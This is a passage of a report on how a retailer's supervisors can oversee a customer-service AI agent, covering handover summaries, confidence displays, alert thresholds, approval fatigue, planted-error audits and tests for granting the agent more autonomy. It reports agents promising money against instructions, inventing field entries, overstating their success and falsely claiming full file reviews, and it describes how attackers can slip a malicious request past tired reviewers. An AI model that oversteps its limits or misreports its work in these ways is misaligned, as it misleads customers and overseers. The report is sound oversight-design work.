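Each time in the table is a link that opens that message in the chat, and each log reference opens the record. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight regular users of AI chatbots, who liked seeing the exact excerpt behind a claim and preferred sources that open inside the chat to ones that open in a separate window. One said she probably wouldn't check a source if she was in a rush. The retailer's software should therefore show the customer's own sentence when Dana points at the time, so she can check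 it quickly without leaving the page.

The code that compares closing messages with the action log can also check the links before Dana sees them. If the summary gives an amount, a date or an order number, the same value should appear in the linked line.

A good summary also saves time. The supervisors' estimate of $6 for an escalated case includes about four minutes for reading up on it. A person reads 120 words in about half a minute. If the new format cuts the reading time from four minutes to two, including a look at one or two links, it saves 80 hours a month across 2,400 escalations, or $2,400.

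### What a supervisor needs as well

Dana can settle Ms. Moreno's case with the ten fields. A supervisor also needs to know what the case shows about the agent and the company's systems. This information would only slow Dana down while a customer is waiting, so the software should keep the part of the summary that contains it closed until the contact is over.

| What the supervisor also needs | In this case |
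|---|---|
| Rules the agent broke | It promised money, which its instructions forbid |
| Whether the trigger came in time | The limit stopped the refund at 10:10, a minute after the promise |
| Other customers with the same problem | 14 other orders that day have a pending second charge |
| What the representative changed | Dana cancelled the charge and corrected the promise |
| Claims without support in the log | None |
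| Version of the agent's software | Needed to count errors before and after an update |

The 14 other orders matter most because they suggest that the checkout page is faulty, and the customers who placed them may all get in touch soon. Neither a representative handling one case at a time nor an agent writing one summary at a time can see this, so the software has to search for similar cases.

Shahid and colleagues describe a good way to record what the representative changed. In their example, a reviewer changes the wording and amount of a credit that an agent proposed, and gives goodwill as the reason. Their draft standard stores the original, the edit and the reason together in a log that participants can add to but not alter. Many companies keep only the final text, so nobody can later see how often people had to correct the agent. Dana could record this with two clicks, one for whether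 she followed the recommendation and one for the reason if she didn't.

When a supervisor has to approve an action, the approval button should name the action's exact effect, such as "Cancel pending charge of $84 on order 48213". If the button is only labeled "Approve" and sits next to a paragraph of text, the supervisor can't be sure what will happen.

### When the customer phones

If Ms. Moreno had called, Dana might have received a summary about a Ms. Marino and order 48230, because "thirteen" and "thirty" sound alike. Links to the transcript don't solve this problem, because speech-recognition software writes the transcript. If the software gets a number wrong, the same error will appear in both the transcript and the summary.

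Transcription software is more likely to make a mistake in a longer number. If it transcribes each digit correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get about 5% of five-digit order numbers wrong, and about 10% of ten-digit phone numbers.

Most of the important details can come from sources other than the caller's voice. Once the caller has entered the code sent to her phone, the software can take her name, address and orders from her account, and amounts from the payment record. She can type any other number on the keypad, or the agent can read it back digit by digit, as "one, three" instead of "thirteen". The summary should label a detail "heard, not confirmed" if no system contains it and the caller hasn't confirmed it.

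On phone calls, the promise field should contain only the words that the software actually played. If a caller interrupts, the agent's text may include the end of a sentence that she never heard.

Representatives will seldom listen to a recording before they take over a call, so they depend on the summary even more than in chat. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) studied a comparable situation, in which people answered questions about videos with an AI's help. In some groups, the AI gave deliberately false answers. People typically accepted these, and those who hadn't watched the relevant part were as confident as they would have been without AI, although their accuracy was low. The summary of a call should therefore link to the few seconds of sound that matter, such as the caller giving her deadline, so that a representative can hear them without playing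 back eight minutes.

### Stating how sure the agent is

The agent can express its confidence in the recommendation as a percentage, in hedging words such as "this should probably work", or by citing its record on similar cases.

A confidence percentage is easy to add to a summary but hard to interpret. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed interpreted "85% confident" in several ways. Some took it as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't have to.

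Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer, which was either right or wrong and had one of five kinds of confidence indicator or none. The answer's perceived accuracy was 3.77 on a five-point scale with a high-confidence indicator and 3.62 with a low-confidence one. Correct answers were rated higher than wrong ones by about the same amount. People trusted the chatbot slightly less when it gave a percentage than a plain "high" or "low" label. Once they learned whether the answer was right, the indicator no longer affected their trust, but trust fell more if the answer had sounded sure than if it had sounded unsure. These people only rated a screenshot, and a representative who has to act on a summary may pay more attention.

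An agent's numerical confidence rating is often wrong. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words and in 80% when it had to choose a number on a scale. Such errors affect the reader's own confidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked factual claims with an AI's advice and rated their confidence in their own decisions from 1 to 7. Their ratings averaged 0.25 points higher when the AI stated high certainty, but only 0.14 points higher when its advice was correct.

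Hedging words help only if they appear in the right places. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 210 people to judge whether an AI had picked the correct piece in a recorded puzzle game. With the AI's own short messages, which often just echoed the instruction it had received, people accepted 78% of its wrong moves and couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. The researchers then added about five words that described the chosen piece precisely, and a hedge on moves they knew were wrong. With these changes, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

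No real agent knows which of its moves are wrong. When the researchers placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which was barely better than chance at identifying errors, the hedges could do more harm than good. Precise descriptions carry over to customer service more easily. Dana can check "Cancel the pending $84 charge on order 48213" but not "resolve the billing issue". A hedge should also name what is uncertain, as in "The agent doesn't know whether the bank will release the money before Friday" rather than "this may take some time".

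The evidence for marking single doubtful words in a summary is discouraging. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that such markings made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at finding its errors. Marking the relations between statements led people to click fewer links and make fewer web searches, perhaps because the markings seemed like a substitute for checking.

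*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of past success rates. In the study, 272 people guessed whether strangers earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time.

| What people saw | Share of correct guesses |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, and that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
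| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did reliably better than people without an AI, and the difference between those two groups could be due to chance. Knowing the AI's overall accuracy barely helped, so a line such as "the agent gets 97% of refunds right" doesn't belong in a summary.

Both kinds of case-by-case figure also misled people. The researchers chose the AI's errors so that the figures were low in half of them, which served as a warning, and high in the other half, which was falsely reassuring. People who saw the AI's accuracy for similar people had 45% lower odds of following a wrong answer when that figure was low than people who saw only the AI's answer. When it was high, their odds were 1.9 times as great. With the confidence score, the odds were 39% lower when the score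 was low and 2.8 times as great when it was high.

The experiment therefore doesn't prove that a track record works better than a confidence score, but the retailer has other reasons to prefer a track record. "Right in 27 of 30 earlier double-charge cases" has one meaning, while people read "90% confident" in several ways. The count also comes from people who checked the results, not from the agent's own estimate.

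A count also shows how little evidence there is. With 27 right out of 30, the true rate could be anywhere from 74% to 97%. Until more cases accumulate, the full group of 30 is a better choice than only the cases in which the second charge was pending, even though those most resemble Ms. Moreno's. If there were six such cases and the agent was right in five, the range would be 44% to 97%, which is too wide to be useful. The summary should note any obvious difference between the present case and the wider group.

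The software should count a recommendation as right only if the money arrived and the customer didn't come back, or if an auditor agreed with it. If it counted every accepted recommendation as right, representatives who accepted out of habit would raise the success rate, and the higher rate would encourage them to accept more.

### How people read an agent's record

Better layouts help people find things in an agent's record, but don't always help them judge it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent worked in a web browser and recorded its steps in text and screenshots.

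In the first study, people used the agent as it was and missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, and only three people noticed. In another task, the agent reported three items in a shopping cart that contained two, and the person believed it.

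The second study compared three ways to condense the record. People recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. The tasks differed between displays, so the ranking is tentative. People who missed errors often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable.

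In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record and compared this new display with the original. With the new display, people correctly identified a wrong answer in 230 seconds instead of 271. But they judged only two more answers correctly (37 of 48 against 35, or 77% against 73%), and they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. When they missed one, they were more confident in their verdict with the new display (4.8 out of 7) than with the original (3.6).

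Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) got a better result in *AgentGUI*, with eight people and a display the researchers had built themselves. Each person answered 14 or 15 questions about one agent's record in the new display and the same number about another agent's record in an older display. With the new display, they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and answered 93% correctly instead of 80%. One person scored only 50% with the older display, and without that score the older display's average would have been about 84%.

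Zhao and colleagues asked people what the agent had done, such as how long it spent on a step or which files it produced. The record contains those answers, so a clearer layout makes them easier to find, and the quiz told people where to look. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues instead asked whether the agent's answer was right, and people often needed information that wasn't in the record to judge that. For example, the aquarium's price depended on whether the family lived in Washington State, and the agent had assumed that they didn't.

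The checklist could also repeat the agent's mistakes, because the researchers built it from the agent's account. If that account wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green check mark. A column of check marks may explain the higher confidence when errors were missed. Both studies are small, and neither tested short customer contacts.

The escalation summary serves both purposes. Dana should be able to find out easily from it whether the agent paid a refund and when it made a promise. It helps her judge whether Ms. Moreno really paid twice only because the "Checked" field comes from the payment system. If the agent filled in that field from its own account of events, the new format would only add better headings to the fluent summary, and Dana would probably trust it more.

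People in the second study praised the list of assumptions and asked to see what the agent had looked for and not found. The assumptions go under "Agent infers", and the unsuccessful searches belong under "Checked", for example "No record of a checkout fault". A missing fact is hard to notice in any layout, and spot checks won't reveal it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews with 17 software developers who described overseeing agents with spot checks and rules of thumb, not full review.

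### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals have long used fixed formats for handing over a case. A common one is SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation). A nurse who phones a doctor states the problem, the relevant history, what she thinks is wrong and what she wants the doctor to do. Like the retailer's format, SBAR puts the recommendation last. Müller and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of SBAR in 2018 and found moderate evidence that it makes patients safer. Eight of the 26 patient outcomes in those studies showed a statistically significant improvement.

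Starmer and colleagues ran the largest test of a fixed format, published in 2014 as *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*. They introduced the I-PASS format for doctors in training at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the doctor taking over repeats back the main points.

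The researchers compared 10,740 hospital admissions from before and after the change. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Unpreventable harm stayed about the same, which suggests that the patients hadn't simply become healthier. The structure added almost no time to spoken handovers, which took 2.5 minutes per patient instead of 2.4.

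The study doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because the hospitals also trained the doctors, had senior staff observe handovers and give feedback, and ran a campaign to change habits. All nine hospitals adopted the program, so the study had no control group. Errors fell by a clear margin at only six of the nine hospitals.

Some of the mechanism should carry over to a retailer. In both settings, a person takes responsibility for a case that someone else knows better, usually in a hurry, and a fixed order makes omissions easy to spot.

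The analogy is limited because doctors in a hurry leave fields empty, which prompts the reader to ask about them, while a language model will fill every field if the form seems to require it. In one case, a model gave a reason for a call that consisted only of a voicemail greeting. The retailer's format should therefore allow "none" and "not known" in every field, and supervisors should check that the agent uses them. If "none" never appeared in 2,400 escalations, they should suspect that the agent was inventing entries.

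A doctor can also question the colleague who is leaving. Dana can question the agent, but its answers may be no more reliable than its summary, so Dana has to rely on the links instead.

Most customer-service software has no equivalent to the repetition at the end of I-PASS. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) examined how agents from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce hand conversations to people. All three pass on the conversation or a summary of it, but the companies' documentation doesn't describe any check that the representative has understood it. Dana's opening line to the customer partly fills this gap, because Ms. Moreno can correct a wrong account of what she wants. But Ms. Moreno can't tell Dana that the second charge is only pending. Dana has to learn that by reading the exact effect on the approval button before she presses it.

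I-PASS also includes contingency plans, but the retailer's format has no field for them. If the bank can't release the $84 before Friday, Dana has to work out by herself what to offer. For cases with a deadline, the agent could add one line to the options, such as "If the bank needs longer, the customer can ask it directly to release the money."

The retailer can gather its own evidence instead of relying on hospitals' by having its software randomly give each escalated case either the old summary or the new one. Suppose 20% of escalated customers now come back within a week, and the new format would cut this to 17%. The supervisors would need about 2,600 cases in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, or a little over two months of escalations. They could learn more quickly by tracking how often customers have to repeat information and how often representatives redo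 a step the agent has already completed, both of which CX Network suggests tracking as signs of wasted effort.

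## How often to report, and what deserves an interruption

An escalation summary covers one customer, but the retailer's supervisors also have to keep track of all the others. Approving closures and large refunds already takes 53 of the 120 hours a month they have for checking the agent's work, so they don't have time to read about everything as it happens. The retailer therefore uses four kinds of report.

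| Report | When it comes | What belongs in it | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | At once | A request for approval, or an alert about harm that a person can still stop | Anything that can wait until morning |
| Daily digest | Every morning | Escalations by trigger, alerts that could wait, closing messages that don't match the action log, and six contacts drawn at random | Error rates, because one day has too few errors |
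| Weekly scorecard | Every Monday | Accuracy and confidence for each kind of action, trends and blind spots | Single cases |
| Incident report | The day of a serious failure, and again once the cause is known | What happened and when, how many customers it affected, what it cost and what is still unknown | Explanations that nobody has checked |

An event deserves an interruption if a person can still change the outcome and waiting would make it worse. Suppose the agent has changed an address without the customer's code, and the parcel leaves at 17:00. A supervisor can still stop the parcel, so the software should alert one immediately. If the agent has wrongly paid a $35 refund, the money is gone, so a supervisor can read about it the next morning. Twenty wrong refunds in an hour do deserve an interruption, because a supervisor can prevent more.

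The double charges from the previous section, which affected fifteen orders in one day, call for an incident report. Hsu and colleagues say that when an agent working without approval fails, a company should be able to halt the dangerous action, limit the damage, preserve important data, undo the changes and recover fully. The retailer's report can follow the same order. Someone switches off the faulty payment step, cancels the pending charges, saves the payment records, writes to the customers and tests the checkout before reopening it.

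### Choosing how many alerts to receive

Alerts come from a detector, a program that reads every contact and flags those that seem to have gone wrong. Judging by the retailer's audits, the agent makes about 224 errors a month, and it also misses about 200 escalations. Allowing for some overlap, we can assume that 400 of the 20,000 monthly contacts, or 2%, contain a serious error. If the detector catches 80% of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other contacts, the monthly load is as follows.

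- Real alerts: 0.80 × 400 = 320
- False alarms: 0.05 × 19,600 = 980
- Total: 1,300 alerts, of which about a quarter are real

At six minutes each, the alerts take 130 hours, more than all the time the supervisors have for checking.

A better agent would barely reduce this load, because most alerts come from contacts where nothing went wrong. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports a critical-error rate of 0.7% in 722 conversation segments from a live customer-support agent. At that rate, the retailer's detector would still raise about 1,100 alerts a month, and only one in ten would flag a real error.

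The definition of an error makes a bigger difference. Experts who reviewed the same support agent found at least one "consultation error", such as an action the customer didn't need, in 9.3% of interactions. If the retailer's detector looked for errors that common, it would raise about 2,400 alerts a month. The supervisors should therefore list the few harms they want to be alerted to, such as lost accounts, misdirected parcels and unsafe products.

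They can then choose the detector's setting based on the hours available. After approvals, 67 hours remain. Now that they have three months of audits, they cut the random audits to 180 a month, which takes 34 hours. They keep about 7 hours for reading digests and testing their own approvals, and up to 25 hours for alerts, which is enough for 250 alerts. Suppose a test on past contacts gave these results for four settings.

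| Errors caught | False alarms | Alerts a month | Share that are real | Hours | Extra time per extra error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.1% | 120 | 83% | 12 | 7 minutes |
| 40% | 0.4% | 238 | 67% | 24 | 12 minutes |
| 65% | 2% | 652 | 40% | 65 | 25 minutes |
| 80% | 5% | 1,300 | 25% | 130 | 65 minutes |

The second setting suits this retailer. It misses 240 errors a month, but hiring someone to read the extra alerts would barely pay for itself. Raising the share of errors caught from 65% to 80% takes over an hour of work per extra error (last column), or about $32, and a wrong small refund costs the retailer about $40.

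The detector can use different settings for different actions. There are only 1,600 address changes a month, so a 5% false-alarm rate for those adds about 80 alerts, or 8 hours of supervisors' time. The supervisors could fit that in if they raised the threshold for alerts about questions and lookups.

Too many alerts may also make people worse at judging each one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, then becomes less reliable with each additional one. For a reviewer who tired after 25 reviews, the safest policy sent 64% of 125 coding-agent actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. Turan notes that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and no real people took part. The exact numbers therefore mean little for a retailer,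 but the assumption has some support.

### Do people still read what they approve?

The clearest measurements come from Anthropic, which has a stake in the results. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

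Anthropic sells the automated check that it compared with these testers, and the check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Still, a fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, and even the fresh testers missed most of the dangerous commands.

The supervisors calculated the retailer's $65 refund limit by assuming that they catch every wrong refund. If they caught only 13.6%, a $2 check would pay for itself only on refunds above about $490.

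People can approve too much even before they have had time to get tired. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 American adults who worked outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the day's tasks called for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. The session took about 11 minutes.

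| Who decided | Overreaching actions approved, of those shown | Overreaching actions that ran, of all |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 40% | 40% |
| An AI model cleared some actions and sent the rest to the person | 46% | 46% |
| The person set a rule for each kind of action: allow, ask or never | 67% | 60% |

The 67% covers only actions that people's own "ask" rules sent back to them. Anyone who chose "never" for a category didn't see those requests, so the people who did see them may have been more willing to approve. The last column avoids this problem by counting every overreaching action, and the group that wrote its own rules still did worst. That group also saw fewer requests, about 11 instead of 18, so fewer requests don't guarantee better decisions. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control.

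People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they wrote, so most of the rules put off the decision. In this group, a person had approved nine in ten of the overreaching actions that ran. A company that adds an approval step for every doubtful action makes the same choice, and the step protects customers only if reviewers reject the actions that overreach.

New users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and after about 750 sessions the share is above 40%. These usage figures are from February 2026 and are summarized in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but the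 figures don't show whether people interrupted at the moments that mattered.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between the first and second half of each person's reviews. Comments per review fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews, and the people whose approval rate rose most tended to cut their comments most. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals, but the study had no independent measure of their quality.

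### Testing whether approval is real

Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, accepts in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. According to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*, IMDA advises companies to require approval at significant checkpoints, audit how well those approvals work, and add automated monitoring.

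The supervisors can start with the approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files, and the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched off approval, often to escape hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a technical command without its effect, so users couldn't tell what they were approving. The retailer's approval buttons already avoid this problem by naming the exact effect.

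Grouping related actions helps with the first. Anthropic's users refuse only 3% of single requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous, but a plan also lets them judge the work as a whole. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend letting reviewers judge related actions together and having software first check whatever needs no judgement. The retailer's software can reject closures with an open order before a supervisor sees them, and show all refund requests from one customer on one screen.

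None of this proves that the supervisors are paying attention, but their rejection rate gives a first indication. Each month they should receive about 52 wrong requests among their 800 (40 closures and 12 large refunds), so careful supervisors would reject about 6.5%. If the rate falls to 2%, either the agent has improved or the supervisors have stopped checking carefully, and the rate alone can't show which.

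Planted errors can show how often supervisors catch wrong requests. The software adds wrong requests to the queue, such as a closure for a customer who only asked how closing works, and blocks the action if a supervisor approves it. Hsu and colleagues suggest the same kind of test for banks. Checking 40 planted requests a month takes under three hours. If the supervisors catch 36, their measured catch rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 96%. If a single supervisor catches 9 out of 10, the range is 60% to 98%, so one month's results are too uncertain to rank supervisors fairly. Supervisors should know that planted errors exist, but not which requests they are.

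The planted errors should resemble the agent's real mistakes. If they are easier to spot, supervisors will catch them more often than they catch real mistakes, and will learn to recognize the tests.

The time a supervisor takes to approve a request is useful but easy to misread. If a check that should take four minutes usually takes 20 seconds, nobody is comparing the photo with the policy. A long time proves less, because a request can sit open while the supervisor talks to a customer. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers submitted their reviews later as they gained experience, even though they wrote fewer comments. The software should therefore also record whether the supervisor opened the photo and the order.

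They also suggest reviewing long runs of approvals. A supervisor who catches every error would approve any given 50 consecutive requests only about 3% of the time, so a run that long is a good reason for a colleague to recheck ten of the requests.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people will adjust their behavior to whatever the company measures. If the retailer paid supervisors by rejection rate, they would reject good requests. The retailer should use the figures to decide when someone needs a break, a different task or fewer requests, but not to set pay.

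Attackers can also exploit tired reviewers. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hid one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, the malicious one got through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. When it sent 26%, none got through until there were about 100 harmless ones. At the retailer, a fraudster could submit dozens of ordinary refund requests above $65 just before a false one. Limiting how many requests one customer or payment card can put in the queue would make this harder.

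### Why the digest needs contacts that nobody escalated

A digest of escalations covers only the cases where the agent, a rule or the customer noticed trouble. If the agent gets worse at noticing, the digest gets shorter, which looks like an improvement. Suppose the agent goes from escalating 90% of the contacts that need a person to escalating 50%. Monthly escalations drop from 2,400 to 1,600, while the number of customers stuck with an agent that can't help them rises from 200 to 1,000.

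Supervisors who read only escalations may also come to distrust the agent on work it does well, since they mostly see it struggling. They would miss a large share of its work too. On Taobao, 35% of the chats the agent started ended without an escalation, and Wang and colleagues found lower ratings across the agent's chats as a whole.

*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a customer-support assistant in live use that records a reason code with each escalation, so the company can track missed escalations by type of risk and by language. A retailer that does the same might see that escalations for safety problems have halved in Spanish but not in English. The codes don't show whether Spanish speakers had fewer accidents or the agent stopped recognizing them, so somebody has to read Spanish chats that the agent didn't escalate.

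The digest therefore includes six contacts a day, which the software draws at random from those the agent kept: two small refunds, one address change, and three questions or order lookups. Over a month, these make up the audit sample of 180, so supervisors never have to spend a whole day on it. If 2% of contacts contain an error, all six will be free of errors on nearly nine days in ten. Reading them is still worthwhile because it is how supervisors learn what the agent's normal work looks like.

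The software has to choose which contacts supervisors review. If supervisors pick six interesting contacts, or skip one because it is long, they can't use the results to estimate an error rate.

### The weekly scorecard

The scorecard fits on one page. The first part compares the agent's average stated confidence with its actual accuracy, action by action.

| Action | Contacts this week | Stated confidence | Actual accuracy, last three months | Source |
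|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2,080 | 98% | 99% (96% to nearly 100%) | Audits |
| Order lookups | 1,610 | 99% | 99% (96% to nearly 100%) | Audits |
| Refunds up to $65 | 370 | 98% | 97% (95% to 98%) | Audits |
| Refunds above $65 | 90 | 98% | 97% (96% to 98%) | Approvals |
| Address changes | 370 | 99% | 99% (96% to nearly 100%) | Audits |
| Account closures | 90 | 98% | 90% (88% to 92%) | Approvals |

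Account closures stand out. The agent is as confident about them as about refunds, but it is wrong more than three times as often.

The accuracy figure for closures and large refunds comes from supervisors' decisions, so it has to allow for the errors they miss. If supervisors reject 9% of closures and catch 90% of planted errors, the true error rate is about 0.09 / 0.90, or 10%.

An agent's confidence can also be more accurate for some kinds of work than for others. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that an agent's overconfidence depends on which tools it uses, and that tools for gathering evidence, such as web search, increase it. The retailer's agent searches a small set of approved pages, which is easier than searching the web, but its confidence could change if the company gave it a larger collection to search.

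Any report that gives an agent's stated confidence should also give its accuracy. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of asking agents for their confidence, and all three overstated the agents' success rate. The scores could still help rank cases by how doubtful they were, but they needed correction before anyone could read them as probabilities. With special training, Hathidara reduced the average gap between confidence and results from 42 points to under 12, but 12 points is still more than the difference between the retailer's best and worst actions.

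The second part of the page shows trends.

| Measure | This week | Average of the previous four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Escalations | 540 | 554 |
| Customers who came back within seven days | 10% | 10% |
| Approval requests rejected | 6% | 6% |
| Planted errors caught | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Closing messages that don't match the action log | 11 | 6 |

The software counts most of these across all contacts, so a change in a single week can be informative. If mismatched closing messages normally average six a week, 11 or more would occur by chance in about 4% of weeks, which is rare enough to justify reading them all. Audit results are much noisier. If supervisors audit 60 small refunds a month and the true error rate is 3%, they would find four or more errors, at least twice the usual number, in about one month in ten. The scorecard therefore shows audited accuracy over three months, and a bad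 week in the audits is a reason to check more refunds before concluding that the agent has got worse.

The last part lists what the figures can't show. In the retailer's case, it would include the following.

- The detector misses about 240 of the 400 serious errors each month.
- Nobody can tell from a chat whether a thief typed it, so some address changes that passed the audit may be fraud.
- Customers who gave up and went to another shop don't appear in the repeat-contact rate.
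- The audits include too few phone calls from people with strong accents to give them a figure of their own.

This list should appear on the page every week, even when it hasn't changed, because a new manager who sees 99% accuracy for address changes won't otherwise know about the thieves.

### Who compiles it

Ordinary software should fill in the counts from the action log, the payment system and the approval records, and the supervisors should supply the audit verdicts. An analyst who reports to neither the supervisors nor the team that buys the agent should put the page together, choose the planted errors and list the blind spots. Mitchell and colleagues advise that the person overseeing an agent should not benefit from having its work approved. Both groups may have a stake in the results, because the page shows the supervisors' catch rate and the buying team may have promised savings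 that depend on a high containment rate.

The agent's supplier shouldn't compile the report either, since suppliers use their own definitions of measures such as resolution. The supplier's dashboard can be one of the analyst's sources if the analyst can check its numbers against the retailer's records.

The agent could produce the page in seconds, but it would be evaluating its own work, and it is least reliable where the scorecard matters most. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents overestimate their success, and coding agents often claimed to have fully reviewed files they had only partly read. An agent also can't list escalations it missed because it didn't recognize the problem.

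If the company adjusts the agent to win approval, and tired supervisors approve whatever reads well, the adjustments will also, over time, favor reports that sound confident and are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as possible but don't claim to have observed it. They suggest watching whether an agent's writing changes in either of these ways as its reviewers tire.

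The agent is good at reading and grouping thousands of messages, so it can still draft a short paragraph on topics customers raised this week but not last week, with links to five examples of each. The analyst opens the links, corrects the paragraph and labels it as the agent's draft.

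## Raising, lowering and renewing the agent's autonomy

The supervisors can also use the scorecard to find approvals they could give up. They approve 800 actions a month. Half are account closures, where the agent is wrong far too often, and half are refunds above $65, where it is right 97% of the time. Suppose the approval records show that most of the wrong refunds involved gift cards or very expensive orders. The supervisors keep approving those and consider letting the agent issue other refunds of up to $200 on its own. That would move about 250 refunds a month, averaging $110, from T2 to T3 and save 17 hours of approvals, worth $500.

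### Setting the test before looking at the data

The tolerable error rate comes from the formula behind the $65 limit. A $2 check on a $200 refund costs more than it saves when the agent gets fewer than 1 in 100 wrong ($2 / $200). The rate could be higher for smaller refunds, but using the strictest figure keeps one rule for the whole group.

Before they count any errors, the supervisors write down this rate, what counts as an error and how many cases they will check, so that nobody can relax the test to fit the result. They also list errors that fail the agent whatever its average. Hsu and colleagues call such conditions floors, and a failed floor blocks an Agent Reliability Profile even when average performance is high. For refunds, one payment to a card that wasn't used to pay for the order would fail the agent.

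The number of cases to check depends on the acceptable chance that an agent that isn't good enough passes by luck. As in the audits, if supervisors check 300 refunds and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If they find one error, they need about 474 cases in total to reach the same conclusion.

| Errors allowed | Checked cases needed | Time at 250 a month | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 0.2% passes | The same at 0.5% |
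|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 5 weeks | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | 474 | 8 weeks | 75% | 31% |
| 2 | 630 | 11 weeks | 87% | 39% |

The shortest test often fails a good agent. An agent that gets only 1 refund in 500 wrong still has a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 300 refunds. A larger sample that allows an error or two is less likely to fail a good agent and no more likely to pass a bad one, so the retailer chooses a sample of 474.

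Supervisors can spoil the test by checking the results repeatedly. Suppose they plan to stop at 300 cases if there are no errors, continue to 474 if there is one, and continue to 630 if there are two. Each check gives an agent with a 1% error rate another chance to pass, and three checks raise its overall chance of passing from 5% to about 9%. Waiting for a clean run is worse, because the same agent will produce 300 correct refunds in a row after about 1,900 cases on average. To keep the chance at 5%, supervisors can either check only once or divide the 5% among the planned checks. With three checks, they would need about 410 cases with no error, 605 with one or 775 with two.

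Some published proposals require a set number of reviews rather than a set number of cases. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that delegate work to AI, recommends moving an agent from full review to spot checks after five review cycles with no critical errors and an error rate below a threshold. But a cycle might contain ten cases or a thousand, and *HAIF* describes its thresholds as informed estimates that still need testing.

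*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), a framework from the company Pheo, lets an agent gain autonomy when people correct its work less often than they did three review periods earlier and less often than a set ceiling. A person must also authorize the change on the record. Taken literally, the first condition would hold back an agent that nobody had corrected in either period, because its correction rate hadn't fallen. Requiring a correction rate below a fixed ceiling over a fixed number of cases avoids that problem.

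### Which cases count

The supervisors already approve all 250 of these refunds each month, so they could count every approval as a checked case. That works only if they examine what they approve. If they catch 90% of wrong refunds, as their planted errors suggest, they need about 330 approvals without a rejection, not 300. If they catch only 13.6%, as testers did with dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, they need about 2,200. Weber and Taneja see the same weakness in their own rule and also recommend planting errors occasionally.

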